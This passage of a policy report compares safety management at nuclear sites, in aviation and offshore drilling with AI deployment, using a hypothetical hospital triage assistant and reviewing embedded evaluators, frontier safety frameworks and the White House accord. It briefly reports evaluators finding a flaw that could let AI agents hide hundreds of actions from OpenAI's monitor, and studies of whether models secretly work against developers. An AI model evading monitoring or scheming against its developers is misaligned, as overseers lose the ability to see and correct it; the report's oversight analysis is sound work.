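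Fewer directives could suit the framework, since the 1995 recommendation was partly a response to wasted paperwork. Cancelling reviews of the department's own oversight is harder to defend on those grounds, because the department keeps ultimate responsibility and needs to know how well its staff judge the contractors.

### Aviation's version

Aviation resembles AI deployment more than a weapons plant does, because its suppliers work in different places and for many customers at once. The National Academies committee that discussed the ValuJet crash and the Boeing door plug divides safety management into three parts. Risk management finds and controls hazards before a product or service goes into use. Safety assurance uses data from operations to check that the controls work. The third part covers each organisation's processes and culture. The committee wants the lead firm to coordinate all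 three across its suppliers.

Inspecting each part that arrives is not enough, because a part can be exactly what the lead firm ordered and still be dangerous in combination with another. The committee therefore asks how a lead firm can make sure that information about a part is passed on with it, such as whether a repair crew has put back the bolts it removed.

Integrated safety management also links the stages of a product's life. The people who monitor an aircraft in service need to know what its designers assumed. If their data show that an assumption was wrong, that should reopen the original risk analysis. The hospital's nurses are in a similar position if B assumed that every letter would be typed but a few clinics still send handwritten ones.

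After the ValuJet crash, investigators recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, monitor an airline's maintenance equally closely whether the airline or a contractor does it. The committee goes further, recommending that the FAA check how an applicant for certification manages safety across all its suppliers, and keep checking after granting the certificate.

The committee leaves some hard questions open, including whether an airline can or should demand the same safety data from its suppliers that it collects itself. It also doubts that the FAA's safety office is ready, because recent events suggest the office may already be struggling to regulate everything it is responsible for. It therefore recommends a review of the office's staffing and expertise. The committee supports its proposals with reasoning and examples of accidents, but offers no measurements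 of whether coordination across suppliers reduces accidents.

One new business model it heard about resembles the paid-access version of the hospital example. An outside company would send revised flight plans and other urgent calculations to autonomous aircraft in flight. The aircraft, a remote pilot, a control centre and that company would share the decisions that a pilot now makes. If the company's service gave a bad answer, the airline would have as little time to notice as the hospital has when A changes its model overnight.

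### The hospital's assistant, function by function

In the open-weight version of the example, the hospital could take the role that the department has at a weapons site. It would sign contracts requiring B, C and E to follow its safety plan and pass the relevant duties to their own suppliers.

To define the work, the hospital decides that the assistant will rank letters about adults and that nurses may override it. The hospital leaves out children because A has reported that the model confuses months with years in small children's ages. Only the hospital should be able to change this scope. If a manager quietly added the children's clinic, B's test on adults' letters would no longer cover all the work, and B might not know.

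The hazard analysis starts with the known weaknesses listed in A's published documentation. B adds what its fine-tuning might have damaged, C adds ways the computing service can fail, and the hospital's clinical safety officer adds ways a wrong ranking can hurt patients.

Someone then has to read the lists together. Suppose C has listed occasional timeouts, in which the model returns no score, and regards them as short delays. The hospital's referral software records a missing score as zero and puts the letter at the bottom of the queue. Neither organisation would see a serious hazard in its own part, but a timeout followed by a zero score could leave a heart patient's letter unread for weeks. E, or a safety engineer employed by the hospital, could find this hazard by asking what happens to a letter after each fault on C's list.

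The simplest control for timeouts is to send any unscored letter to a nurse. Other controls involve a conflict that only one organisation can settle.

Suppose the hospital receives 200 letters a day and has 50 fast appointments. With an urgency threshold of 0.80, the assistant flags 40 letters and misses four that a doctor would call urgent. At 0.70, it flags 60 and misses two. B may prefer the lower threshold because it makes the model look safer, but B does not have to find the ten extra appointments. The hospital could keep the threshold at 0.80 and have a nurse read the 20 letters that score between 0.70 and 0.80. If she spots the two urgent ones, 42 patients need fast appointments, which the clinics can manage. The hospital must make this decision because it knows the clinics' capacity and is responsible for the patients who wait.

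**Perform the work within the controls.** B can confirm that the model passed its test, C that the servers are ready, and the head nurse that her staff know when to override a ranking. One person at the hospital, probably its medical director, should then authorise the start. That person should see the evidence behind each confirmation, because each can depend on an assumption about the other two.

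**Collect feedback.** E compares the rankings with doctors' later decisions, and nurses report rankings that look wrong. If letters containing SOB start to drop in the rankings again, the hospital has to choose either B's repair or C's and tell both companies, so that they do not both act. B should also warn other hospitals that use the same fine-tuned model, much as the department's sites share operating experience.

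The hospital would need authority in every function but would do little of the technical work. It would also need someone who understands that work well enough to question it, the same expertise the safety board told the department to acquire in 1995.

### Hazards that nobody can list in advance

Before work starts, the framework requires the parties to agree on standards that will provide adequate assurance of safety if followed. That is realistic for the pipe because the amount of plutonium in it limits how much can escape, and engineers have long experience with contaminated dust.

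Nobody can set a similar limit on the ways a referral letter might mislead a language model, and tests help less than they seem to. If B tests 500 letters and finds no dangerous errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (3 divided by 500) at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 200 letters a day would produce roughly one dangerous error a day. This estimate holds only if future letters resemble the tested ones.

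Aviation has a milder form of this problem. The National Academies committee points out that batteries overheated when Boeing switched to more powerful lithium-ion ones, an apparently small change to a well-understood aircraft. It warns that something unexpected may happen even after the best analysis, and that some gaps in knowledge become visible only with experience.

This means the hospital has to rely more on feedback than a nuclear site would. It could have nurses rank every letter for the first month without seeing the assistant's scores, then compare the two lists. It could also start with one clinic. Both measures would limit how many patients a new fault could reach, though neither would predict every fault.

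### A model that changes after approval

The contractor at a nuclear site may change a facility or procedure without the department's permission if the change stays within the safety analysis the department has approved. A change that goes beyond the analysis raises what the department calls an unreviewed safety question and needs approval first. Any change to the technical safety requirements, which set the most important operating limits, also needs approval.

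A similar rule would suit C's inference software. C could install a new version on its own if none of the 500 old letters crossed the two-week line, and would otherwise have to ask the hospital. The nuclear method depends on engineers who can often judge a change from its description, but C would have to run the comparison every time.

Small changes can also add up. If each update shifts scores by 0.01 in the same direction and C compares each one only with the version before it, ten updates could shift scores by 0.10 without any comparison triggering an alarm. C should therefore compare every update with the version that the hospital originally approved. In 2020, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board raised the same concern about the department's August 2018 proposal to stop approving the yearly updates of contractors' safety analyses, arguing that this would make the cumulative effect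 of changes harder to judge. The board also found that sites applied the rule on unreviewed safety questions inconsistently because the department had issued only non-binding guidance.

The paid-access version is harder because A may update its model for thousands of customers on the same day without any hospital's approval. The hospital could pay for access to a fixed version and test each successor before switching, but once A retired the fixed version, the hospital would have to accept a new one or stop using the assistant.

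### Partners beyond the reach of a contract

The department can impose its framework because it owns the sites and pays the contractors. It also promises to cover their liability for nuclear accidents, and considers that promise critical to hiring them. The hospital owns neither C's data centre nor A's model, and has much less to offer in return.

The clause would need rewriting because its strictest flow-down duty applies to hazardous work on a site that the department owns or leases, and C and B probably never enter the hospital. An AI version would have to apply to everyone who can change the system, wherever they work.

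A flow-down clause also binds only companies in the chain of contracts. In the open-weight version, B accepts A's licence when it downloads the weights, but A promises B almost nothing about safety. The coordination duty in Part 851 is more useful here, because it applies to companies that have no contract with each other. A law for AI could similarly require B, C and the hospital to agree on roles. Such a law would be much harder to apply to A, which may have thousands of unknown users and no practical way to coordinate with them.

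### Frontier safety frameworks

Large AI developers have their own safety management documents, the best known of which are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each company commits to testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and links stronger safeguards to higher levels of ability.

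These frameworks share some of the logic of integrated safety management. The company analyses a hazard before proceeding, chooses controls that match its severity, and has senior people decide whether to release the model. But the company's analysis starts from what the model can do, while the department's starts from a particular job. Misreading SOB crosses none of the thresholds, so A could follow such a framework perfectly while the hospital's breathless patients waited too long.

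The companies also approve their own frameworks and can revise them. A contractor at a weapons site needs the department's approval for its safety management system, and the department can stop work if the contractor breaks the agreed requirements.

None of the three frameworks can bind a host, a fine-tuner or an operator by itself, because a company cannot create duties for others by publishing a policy about its own conduct. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic undertook to document how models that needed its higher level of protection would meet the standard when they ran in a partner's environment. This undertaking resembles the main contractor's responsibility "regardless of the performer", but it bound only Anthropic. Whether the partner had a matching duty depended on its contract, and developers rarely publish their contracts with hosts.

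The conditions Anthropic published in August 2026 for outside evaluators are closer to a flow-down clause, because an evaluator must meet them to test an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards. They do not cover companies that host or fine-tune released models. For its open-weight models, OpenAI could only advise businesses that they might need extra safeguards.

To bind hosts as the department binds its contractors, a developer would have to write its framework into its hosting contracts. Those contracts would require the host to run specified filters, announce changes to its software, stop when ordered to, and impose the same terms on any company whose computers it rents. A developer that releases its weights openly cannot do this for downloaded copies, because anyone can host them without signing a hosting contract.

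## Checking that a shared safety framework works in practice

A contractor can win approval for a good safety plan and then go on working as before. The US Department of Energy therefore had to check whether each contractor had an adequate system on paper, and then whether people followed it.

### Two reviews at each site

The department began at ten priority facilities and reviewed each contractor's system in two phases. In Phase I, a team checked whether the written system covered the five functions of integrated safety management. In Phase II, a team checked whether managers and workers followed it. For the pipe job in the old plutonium building, a Phase I team would look for a procedure that required the fire and radiation specialists to plan together. A Phase II team would ask the foreman who had planned the job.

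The review teams worked for the department, which also relied on the contractors for its weapons work. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board provided an outside check, but it could only make recommendations, not give orders. The Department of Energy's *Recommendation 95-2, Integrated Safety Management*, an index of the letters and hearings that followed the board's 1995 recommendation, shows some of what the board could do without that power. The department accepted the recommendation only partially in January 1996. The board's staff then examined the department's own reviews, including Phase I at the Hanford tank farms (underground stores of radioactive waste in Washington State) and Phase II at the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee. The board scheduled seven public meetings on the subject between September 1998 and February 2001.

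The board could also set a deadline for the department to respond, but not for it to fix the problems. In October 2001 it gave the department 45 days to respond to its concerns about Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that includes Y-12. Sixty days later the department wrote to ask for more time.

Oversight continued after a review was passed. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board sent its staff's report on the tank farms' Phase I review in January 1999. It wrote about the tank farms' feedback programmes in October 2001, and the department was still writing to it about their safety system in October 2004. The board closed the recommendation on 21 November 2006, a little over eleven years after issuing it.

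### Three equal users at the Nevada Test Site

At the Nevada Test Site, where the United States used to explode nuclear weapons underground, no user was obviously in charge. Bechtel Nevada did most of the hands-on work, and two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, ran experiments there. These three main users counted as equals, and other agencies did hazardous work too. TECH-36, a 2006 report for the board, identified coordinating the three as the site's major difficulty. Board member Bruce Matthews wrote it with help from his former colleague DiNunno.

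Before 2000, when the site had its Phase II review, its nuclear facilities had almost no approved safety analyses, mainly because little nuclear work had been done there since the 1992 moratorium on testing.

The users had equal standing, so the department's local office made them all follow one set of site operating standards and introduced permits that ranked them building by building. At the Device Assembly Facility, for example, Livermore held the primary permit and answered to the office's manager, while Los Alamos held a secondary permit and answered to Livermore. Neither organisation was in charge of the other anywhere else.

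Matthews thought the system looked confusing on paper but apparently worked. Staff from both laboratories told him that operations were safer in Nevada than at their own sites. When he ranked the seven weapons sites, Nevada did as well as the factories and better than the laboratories, although it housed the same kinds of researchers as the laboratories did. He suggested that habits from the years of underground testing explained this, so the permits may be only part of the reason.

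The site also had an easy workload. Its managers had little experience of running a strict programme at high speed, and Matthews warned that the approvals for riskier work could become too cumbersome if the pace increased. The site also relied on consultants to write its safety analyses, which is a poor way to build the in-house understanding that Britain's nuclear regulator expects of a licensee. Several hospitals sharing one AI assistant could copy the ranked permits, with one hospital responsible for the shared system and the others accountable to that hospital, but they would have to approve changes much faster than Nevada did.

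### What was still weak after ten years

In 2000 the department declared that every site had completed the initial work of putting the framework in place. The board's reviews of five sites in 2003 and 2004 suggested that this work was incomplete. All five had formal procedures and pre-job briefings, but the board found deficiencies in planning, hazard analysis, controls and feedback. In 2004 the board also issued a new recommendation on the oversight of complex, high-hazard organisations, and the department responded by promising to revitalise integrated safety management. By then the board had begun to suspect that the framework had turned into paperwork, and it produced TECH-36 to find out whether this was true.

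Matthews took what he called a vertical slice through each of the seven weapons sites. He typically interviewed five managers, starting with the most senior, then watched three operations and questioned the people doing them. He spent only two days at each site and admitted that the result was a quick impression.

Formal planning had improved everywhere, but he could not say whether the sites had become safer. The rate of injuries that cost working days had fallen by more than half in 12 years. But the rate before 1990 had been nearly 50% lower than in the early 1990s, so part of the fall could have come from a change in how sites counted injuries. The numbers of serious accident investigations, enforcement actions and operational emergencies had not fallen. At Livermore, the injury rate had improved steadily since 1990, but over the same period the laboratory had four accidents serious enough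 for a formal investigation.

Most of the problems arose where people did the hazardous work. At some sites, workers saw the framework as a burden designed by senior managers who did not know the job. At Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, some operators could not name the hazards or controls in their own work, even though the plant relied on them to stop when something looked wrong. They followed written steps exactly, which works well until something happens that the steps do not cover. A nurse who reads the letters scoring between 0.70 and 0.80 without knowing why would be in the same position if the assistant started making a new kind of mistake.

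Matthews found that sites generally documented each organisation's roles well, but ownership of the boundaries between organisations, such as those covered by agreements between a building's manager and its tenants, was often weak. At Pantex, one weapon's safety analysis sat inside a building's analysis, which sat inside the whole site's, and this could leave people unsure who owned the combination and who authorised the work.

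He also found no process for holding people to account for latent errors, which are mistakes that stay hidden until someone else's work exposes them. His examples included a specialist who writes a procedure that nobody can follow and a manager who provides too little money to work safely. C's engineers made such an error when they changed the inference software without a comparison, and under most of the arrangements discussed so far, nobody would ask them about it afterwards.

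Feedback was the least effective function. Matthews warned the department to watch for managers who downgraded incidents to protect their performance payments. Contract penalties can therefore distort the records that reviewers rely on.

The best site was the tritium operation at Savannah River in South Carolina, where managers had to walk round the workplace every week. Y-12 had improved markedly in about two years after a run of near misses, although its workload was fairly light at the time. The factories did better than the laboratories, partly because they repeated the same operations and partly because many researchers trusted their own expertise more than the paperwork. AI companies are probably closer to the laboratories. Their experiments change constantly, and the specialists who run them may think safety procedures are for people with less expertise.

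The board closed its 1995 recommendation ten months after publishing these findings. By then the department had taken on the revival under the 2004 recommendation, so the closure is weak evidence that the old problems had been resolved.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had most probably touched a very hot air duct, in a part of the aircraft where the crew could not fight a fire. *The Nimrod Review*, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report for the government, concluded that the danger had been in the design for decades and that a competent safety case should have found it.

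Three organisations worked on a safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, analysed the hazards. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the work and accepted the result.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ supported the result without checking it properly. The project team had delegated the job to a relatively junior person with too little supervision. All three tended to assume that an aircraft with about 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed.

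A table of duties like the hospital's would have had every cell filled, with an author, a checker and somebody to accept the work. But BAE could expect QinetiQ, the adviser, to catch mistakes, QinetiQ could treat the content as BAE's responsibility, and the project team could point to QinetiQ's support. Counting the documents would not have revealed this problem, but going through the list of hazards and asking who was dealing with each unresolved one would have revealed it within an hour or so.

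Haddon-Cave recommended an independent regulator, and the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. It makes the airworthiness rules, checks that the armed forces follow them, and approves the companies that design and maintain military aircraft. The reforms also created duty holders, named senior officers who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. The Authority is outside their chain of command and checks how they manage that risk.

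### Evaluators inside OpenAI

AI developers mostly check their own safety frameworks. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

OpenAI had already tried something similar. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A document describing the monitor would have passed a Phase I review, but the researchers found this vulnerability, as a Phase II review would, because they could see the internal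 code and talk to technical staff.

The follow-up was weaker. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed.

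On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluation. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms of the agreements at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo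 researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

METR will look for misconduct by models during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A longer second assessment should follow in early 2027. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. This looks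 much like contract work to thezvi, who cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI pays the other three firms, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements without mentioning fees.

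Employees without OpenAI's prior approval can have a substantive conversation with Apollo, one of the assessors, only after Apollo has involved the company, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this work, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual researchers as well. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms largely support the magazine's account.

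TECH-36 gives a reason to take the restrictions seriously. Matthews learned most by comparing what senior managers told him with what operators said at their workplaces. If Pantex's managers had chosen the operators he met, they would presumably have picked ones who could name the hazards.

The larger omission, as thezvi points out, is that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo's work comes closest because it covers whether OpenAI would detect subversion by its models. The four assessments could still produce more important findings than a compliance check would, and OpenAI let the assessors in voluntarily. But if OpenAI broke a rule in its Preparedness Framework during those months, none of the assessors would be responsible for noticing.

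### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a wider role for evaluators than OpenAI's assessors have. They are to watch models in training, follow release decisions, speak directly to employees and verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and they can report incidents. This would be a continuous Phase II review if Anthropic's practice matches its announcement. Anthropic says that many details are still undecided and that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

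The main objection is that Accenture has financial and business ties to Anthropic. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of Accenture's staff to use Claude.

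On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be meaningfully independent and to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet that condition. A harsh report could harm a partnership that earns Accenture money elsewhere, even if nobody at Anthropic ever mentions that risk.

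METR fits the letter's conditions better, and Anthropic has discussed a role for it that METR would fund itself. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, questions METR's independence too, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Anthropic had another form of influence over METR's recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR worked unpaid and approved the final text, but that Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

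How evaluators are paid and how much access they get are separate problems. METR is unpaid at OpenAI and sees one training run, while Accenture is paid at Anthropic and may see far more. An unpaid evaluator with limited access could easily miss a hazard that a paid one with broad access would find, but the paid one might describe it more gently. Pooled funding would reduce the pressure to soften findings but would not widen access.

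### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its clauses. Each company agrees to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, to have an internal team check that the controls work, and to hire or work with an outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems they reveal.

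The clause on auditors rightly requires the outside auditor to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", which is close to the purpose of Phase II. The signatories left almost everything else for themselves to decide. The accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes. The companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, but none of the four commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

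*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the arrangement as voluntary and reliant on corporate self-policing. It therefore gives the public less assurance than the nuclear board did, even though the board could not issue orders either. Congress created and funds the board, the President appoints its members, and the energy department cannot replace them with friendlier ones.

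OpenAI presents its four assessments as part of its commitments under the accord. That may be right, since an evaluator who studies one control counts as an outside assessor. But a company can then honour the accord through a series of narrow studies, without anyone examining its whole framework.

Illinois requires audits from 2028, so a developer covered by the law will not be able to escape a check by leaving a voluntary scheme. How much the audits reveal will depend on who selects the auditor, how much the auditor may see, and what becomes public. An auditor who only compared a developer's documents with the statute would be repeating Phase I every time.

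### Hazards in a partner's systems

The fault in the Irregular tests was an open connection in Irregular's network, which Anthropic did not operate. An evaluator inside Anthropic could have read every prompt and transcript, but to find the connection before a run, the evaluator would have needed to test that network or make someone else test it.

The announced schemes give no evaluator that right. OpenAI's assessors study OpenAI's models, records and staff. Anthropic's announcement describes what evaluators can see within Anthropic. The accord's signatories each promise to control their own technology, so a cloud company that hosts a signatory's model, or a firm that fine-tunes it, has made no such promise unless it also signed. OpenAI has said it will review how it works with outside testers, including isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notification. That could lead to better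 contracts with companies like Irregular, but OpenAI would still check them.

The nuclear board could follow a hazard from one contractor to another because federal law gives it access to the sites and requires contractors to cooperate. On one visit to Nevada, Matthews questioned staff from both laboratories and learned about Bechtel's work.

| Checker | Who appoints it | What it may see | What it may publish | Access to partners |
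|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear safety board | President, with the Senate's approval | Defence nuclear sites, their staff and records | Letters and reports, apart from secret matter | Yes, to the contractors at those sites |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff | Two reports, with possible redactions | None announced |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models and alignment tests | Nothing about models used only internally | None announced |
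| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's | Incidents, under rules not yet settled | None announced |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Whatever the company agrees | No duty to publish | None promised |

### Following one hazard through the hospital

The hospital can use Matthews' vertical slice to check whether its own arrangement is in force. It should pick one hazard that crosses an interface and follow it through every organisation involved. C's timeouts are a good choice because the hospital's plan relies on every unscored letter reaching a nurse.

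E, the outside evaluator, could begin by asking the medical director, B's engineer, C's support technician and the nurse what happens to a letter without a score, and who fixes the fault if it happens often. Their answers should match. If C's technician thinks a timeout only causes a delay, the hazard analysis never reached the person who will see the fault first.

E should then test the control by triggering it. E can submit dummy letters, clearly marked in the records so that they take no real appointments, and have C withhold the scores. If 29 dummy letters in a row reach a nurse, E can be about 95% confident that the control works at least 90% of the time, because a less reliable control would pass all 29 trials less than 5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 29 is about 0.047). The letters should arrive at different hours and after software updates, since E would learn little about how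 the control works on a Sunday night by running every trial on a quiet Tuesday.

Drills like this are useful because they need little access. A large cloud company will rarely let a hospital's evaluator inspect its systems, but it has less reason to refuse a test that it runs itself on dummy letters. If C refuses even that, E can send letters long enough to cause a timeout and see what comes back. The same approach works with A in the paid-access version. These tests would show E that a control had failed, but often not why, so the hospital would still need a contract that obliges C and A to explain.

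E should also check the records for this hazard to see whether anybody has closed the item in the hazard list, and on what evidence. An entry that has been open for six months with nobody's name beside it is a small version of the Nimrod problem. E should then check whether any repair has been independently tested. METR and Redwood had only OpenAI's word that their findings were fixed, but the hospital can have E repeat the drill after C reports a repair.

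E should also find an occasion when the arrangement caused a delay or an expense, such as C holding back an update until a comparison was complete or the hospital paying for extra nursing hours. If a year of monthly updates has produced no delay, the updates may all have been good, or C may have stopped waiting for reports. To find out which, E can send C an update without B's signed test report, for a copy of the system that handles no patients, and see whether C installs it.

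E's position is also weak, because the hospital pays it and could withhold a bad result. The contract could require E to send its findings to B and C at the same time as the hospital, and to the regulator if a serious fault stays open past an agreed date. It could also let E choose whom to interview. These terms would give E two freedoms that Apollo lacks at OpenAI. They would cost the hospital very little compared with the $1 billion that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend.

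A drill on timeouts only provides evidence about timeouts. For the next drill, E could choose a hazard from the nurses' complaints instead of the written plan, because the people who wrote the plan are the least likely to know what they left out.

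## Who may approve, limit or stop the system

If E's drill shows that unscored letters are not reaching a nurse, somebody has to act on the result. An organisation can approve a model or a new version for use. It can also limit use by contract, with filters, or by training the model to refuse certain requests, and it can stop a running system. In the paid-access version of the hospital example, A approves each new model, A and the hospital limit its use, and A, C and the hospital can each stop the ranking.

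The powers to approve, limit and stop a system call for different kinds of knowledge. Someone approving a release may have weeks to review test results, while someone stopping a system may have only a minute to act on a single warning sign.

### Who commanded the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, off the coast of Louisiana. Eleven people died, and oil and gas flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP had leased the rig from Transocean, which also ran it. In an emergency, the crew could use a disconnect system meant to close the well and free the rig from it.

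According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), two Transocean employees shared command of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to the well, and the captain was in charge when it was moving or in an emergency. The Coast Guard blamed a clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, for a classification that allowed this arrangement.

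After the explosions, the supervisor of the underwater equipment came to the bridge and said he was disconnecting. The captain told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting. BP's representative, standing beside the panel, said the crew had closed the well, but when the supervisor insisted, the representative told him to press the button. The supervisor pressed it. The panel seemed to respond normally, but he realised that the signal had never left it because there was no hydraulic power.

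The installation manager arrived about five minutes later. The captain, who did not know that he had the authority to disconnect the rig himself, asked the manager for permission. The manager gave it and the captain ordered the disconnection, but the supervisor replied that he had already tried.

Captain Hung Nguyen of the Coast Guard, who helped lead the investigation into the Gulf oil spill, complained that three people had given key commands: the captain, a Transocean manager and BP's representative (Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010)). Testimony reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010) suggested that few of the crew knew who was in charge on the night of the accident.

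The confusion may not have changed the outcome. The Coast Guard concluded only that it may have affected the decision to disconnect, and the equipment failed when the supervisor tried to disconnect. The response to the gas alarms is better evidence that someone needed clear authority to stop operations. Several alarms sounded on the bridge, but nobody shut down the main engines, and the bridge crew had neither training nor procedures for deciding when to do so. The Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have avoided or delayed the explosions in the engine room area.

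The crew had also set some gas detectors to report to the control panel without sounding an alarm, so that false alarms would not wake people. It had bypassed an automatic electrical shutdown too, and the chief electrician had heard that the bypass was five years old.

### Everyone may stop, one person may restart

The Coast Guard investigators recommended rules to make clear who was in charge of a rig in normal operation and in an emergency. In April 2013 the US government added two requirements, now 30 CFR 250.1930 and 250.1931, to its offshore safety regulations.

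Section 250.1930, on stop work authority, requires the company's safety programme to give everyone on the site the authority and responsibility to stop work or refuse a task when there is an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. An imminent danger is anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way.

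Stopped work may resume only when the person with ultimate work authority determines that the danger is over or never existed, and somebody must put that decision in writing as soon as practicable. Under section 250.1931, the company must identify this person and make sure everyone knows who it is, including when the responsibility passes to somebody else. If several facilities are attached or working close together, such as a floating rig and a platform, one person must have authority over the whole operation. In an emergency, that person may take whatever action he or she judges most effective.

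With such a rule, one person on the Deepwater Horizon could have ordered the disconnection without asking anyone, and the crew would have known who that person was. The supervisor would also have had clear protection when he defied the captain.

It makes sense to treat stopping and restarting differently because an unnecessary stop usually just wastes time, while a late one can kill people. If a foreman with a deadline could restart the work alone, a worker's right to stop it would mean little. But the rule depends on people recognising danger, and it doesn't help if the control panel has failed. It also assumes that stopping is the safe choice, which is less certain in a hospital.

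### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI made the best-known attempt by AI companies to approve releases jointly. According to Microsoft (2023), they set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. Any model that reached a threshold would need a review before its first release or before either company used it in another product.

For each review, staff documented how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, and included results from simulated attacks and sometimes from outside evaluators. Microsoft named GPT-4 as one of the models reviewed this way. It also reviewed each product separately afterwards, since some safeguards exist only in the product.

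A New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, cast doubt on how far the board controlled releases. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the magazine reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India through Bing in 2022 without telling them. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Windows Central describes an account that OpenAI's Sam Altman kept quiet about the test, and adds that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

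Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 could still be true, because the review may have taken place between the Indian test and the general release. That would mean the launch needed the board's approval but the test did not, even though the test also involved real users.

If the report is right, the board could refuse approval but could not prevent the test, because Microsoft had both the model and a search engine to put it in. The transport minister who will authorise self-driving vehicles in Britain can enforce a refusal by law. A joint board without legal powers needs another way to enforce its refusals, such as having the builder keep the model until the board approves its use.

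No public document appears to show whether the board still exists or meets. The companies did not mention it when they announced a new agreement in October 2025 (OpenAI (2025)) or when they amended that agreement in April 2026 (OpenAI (2026)).

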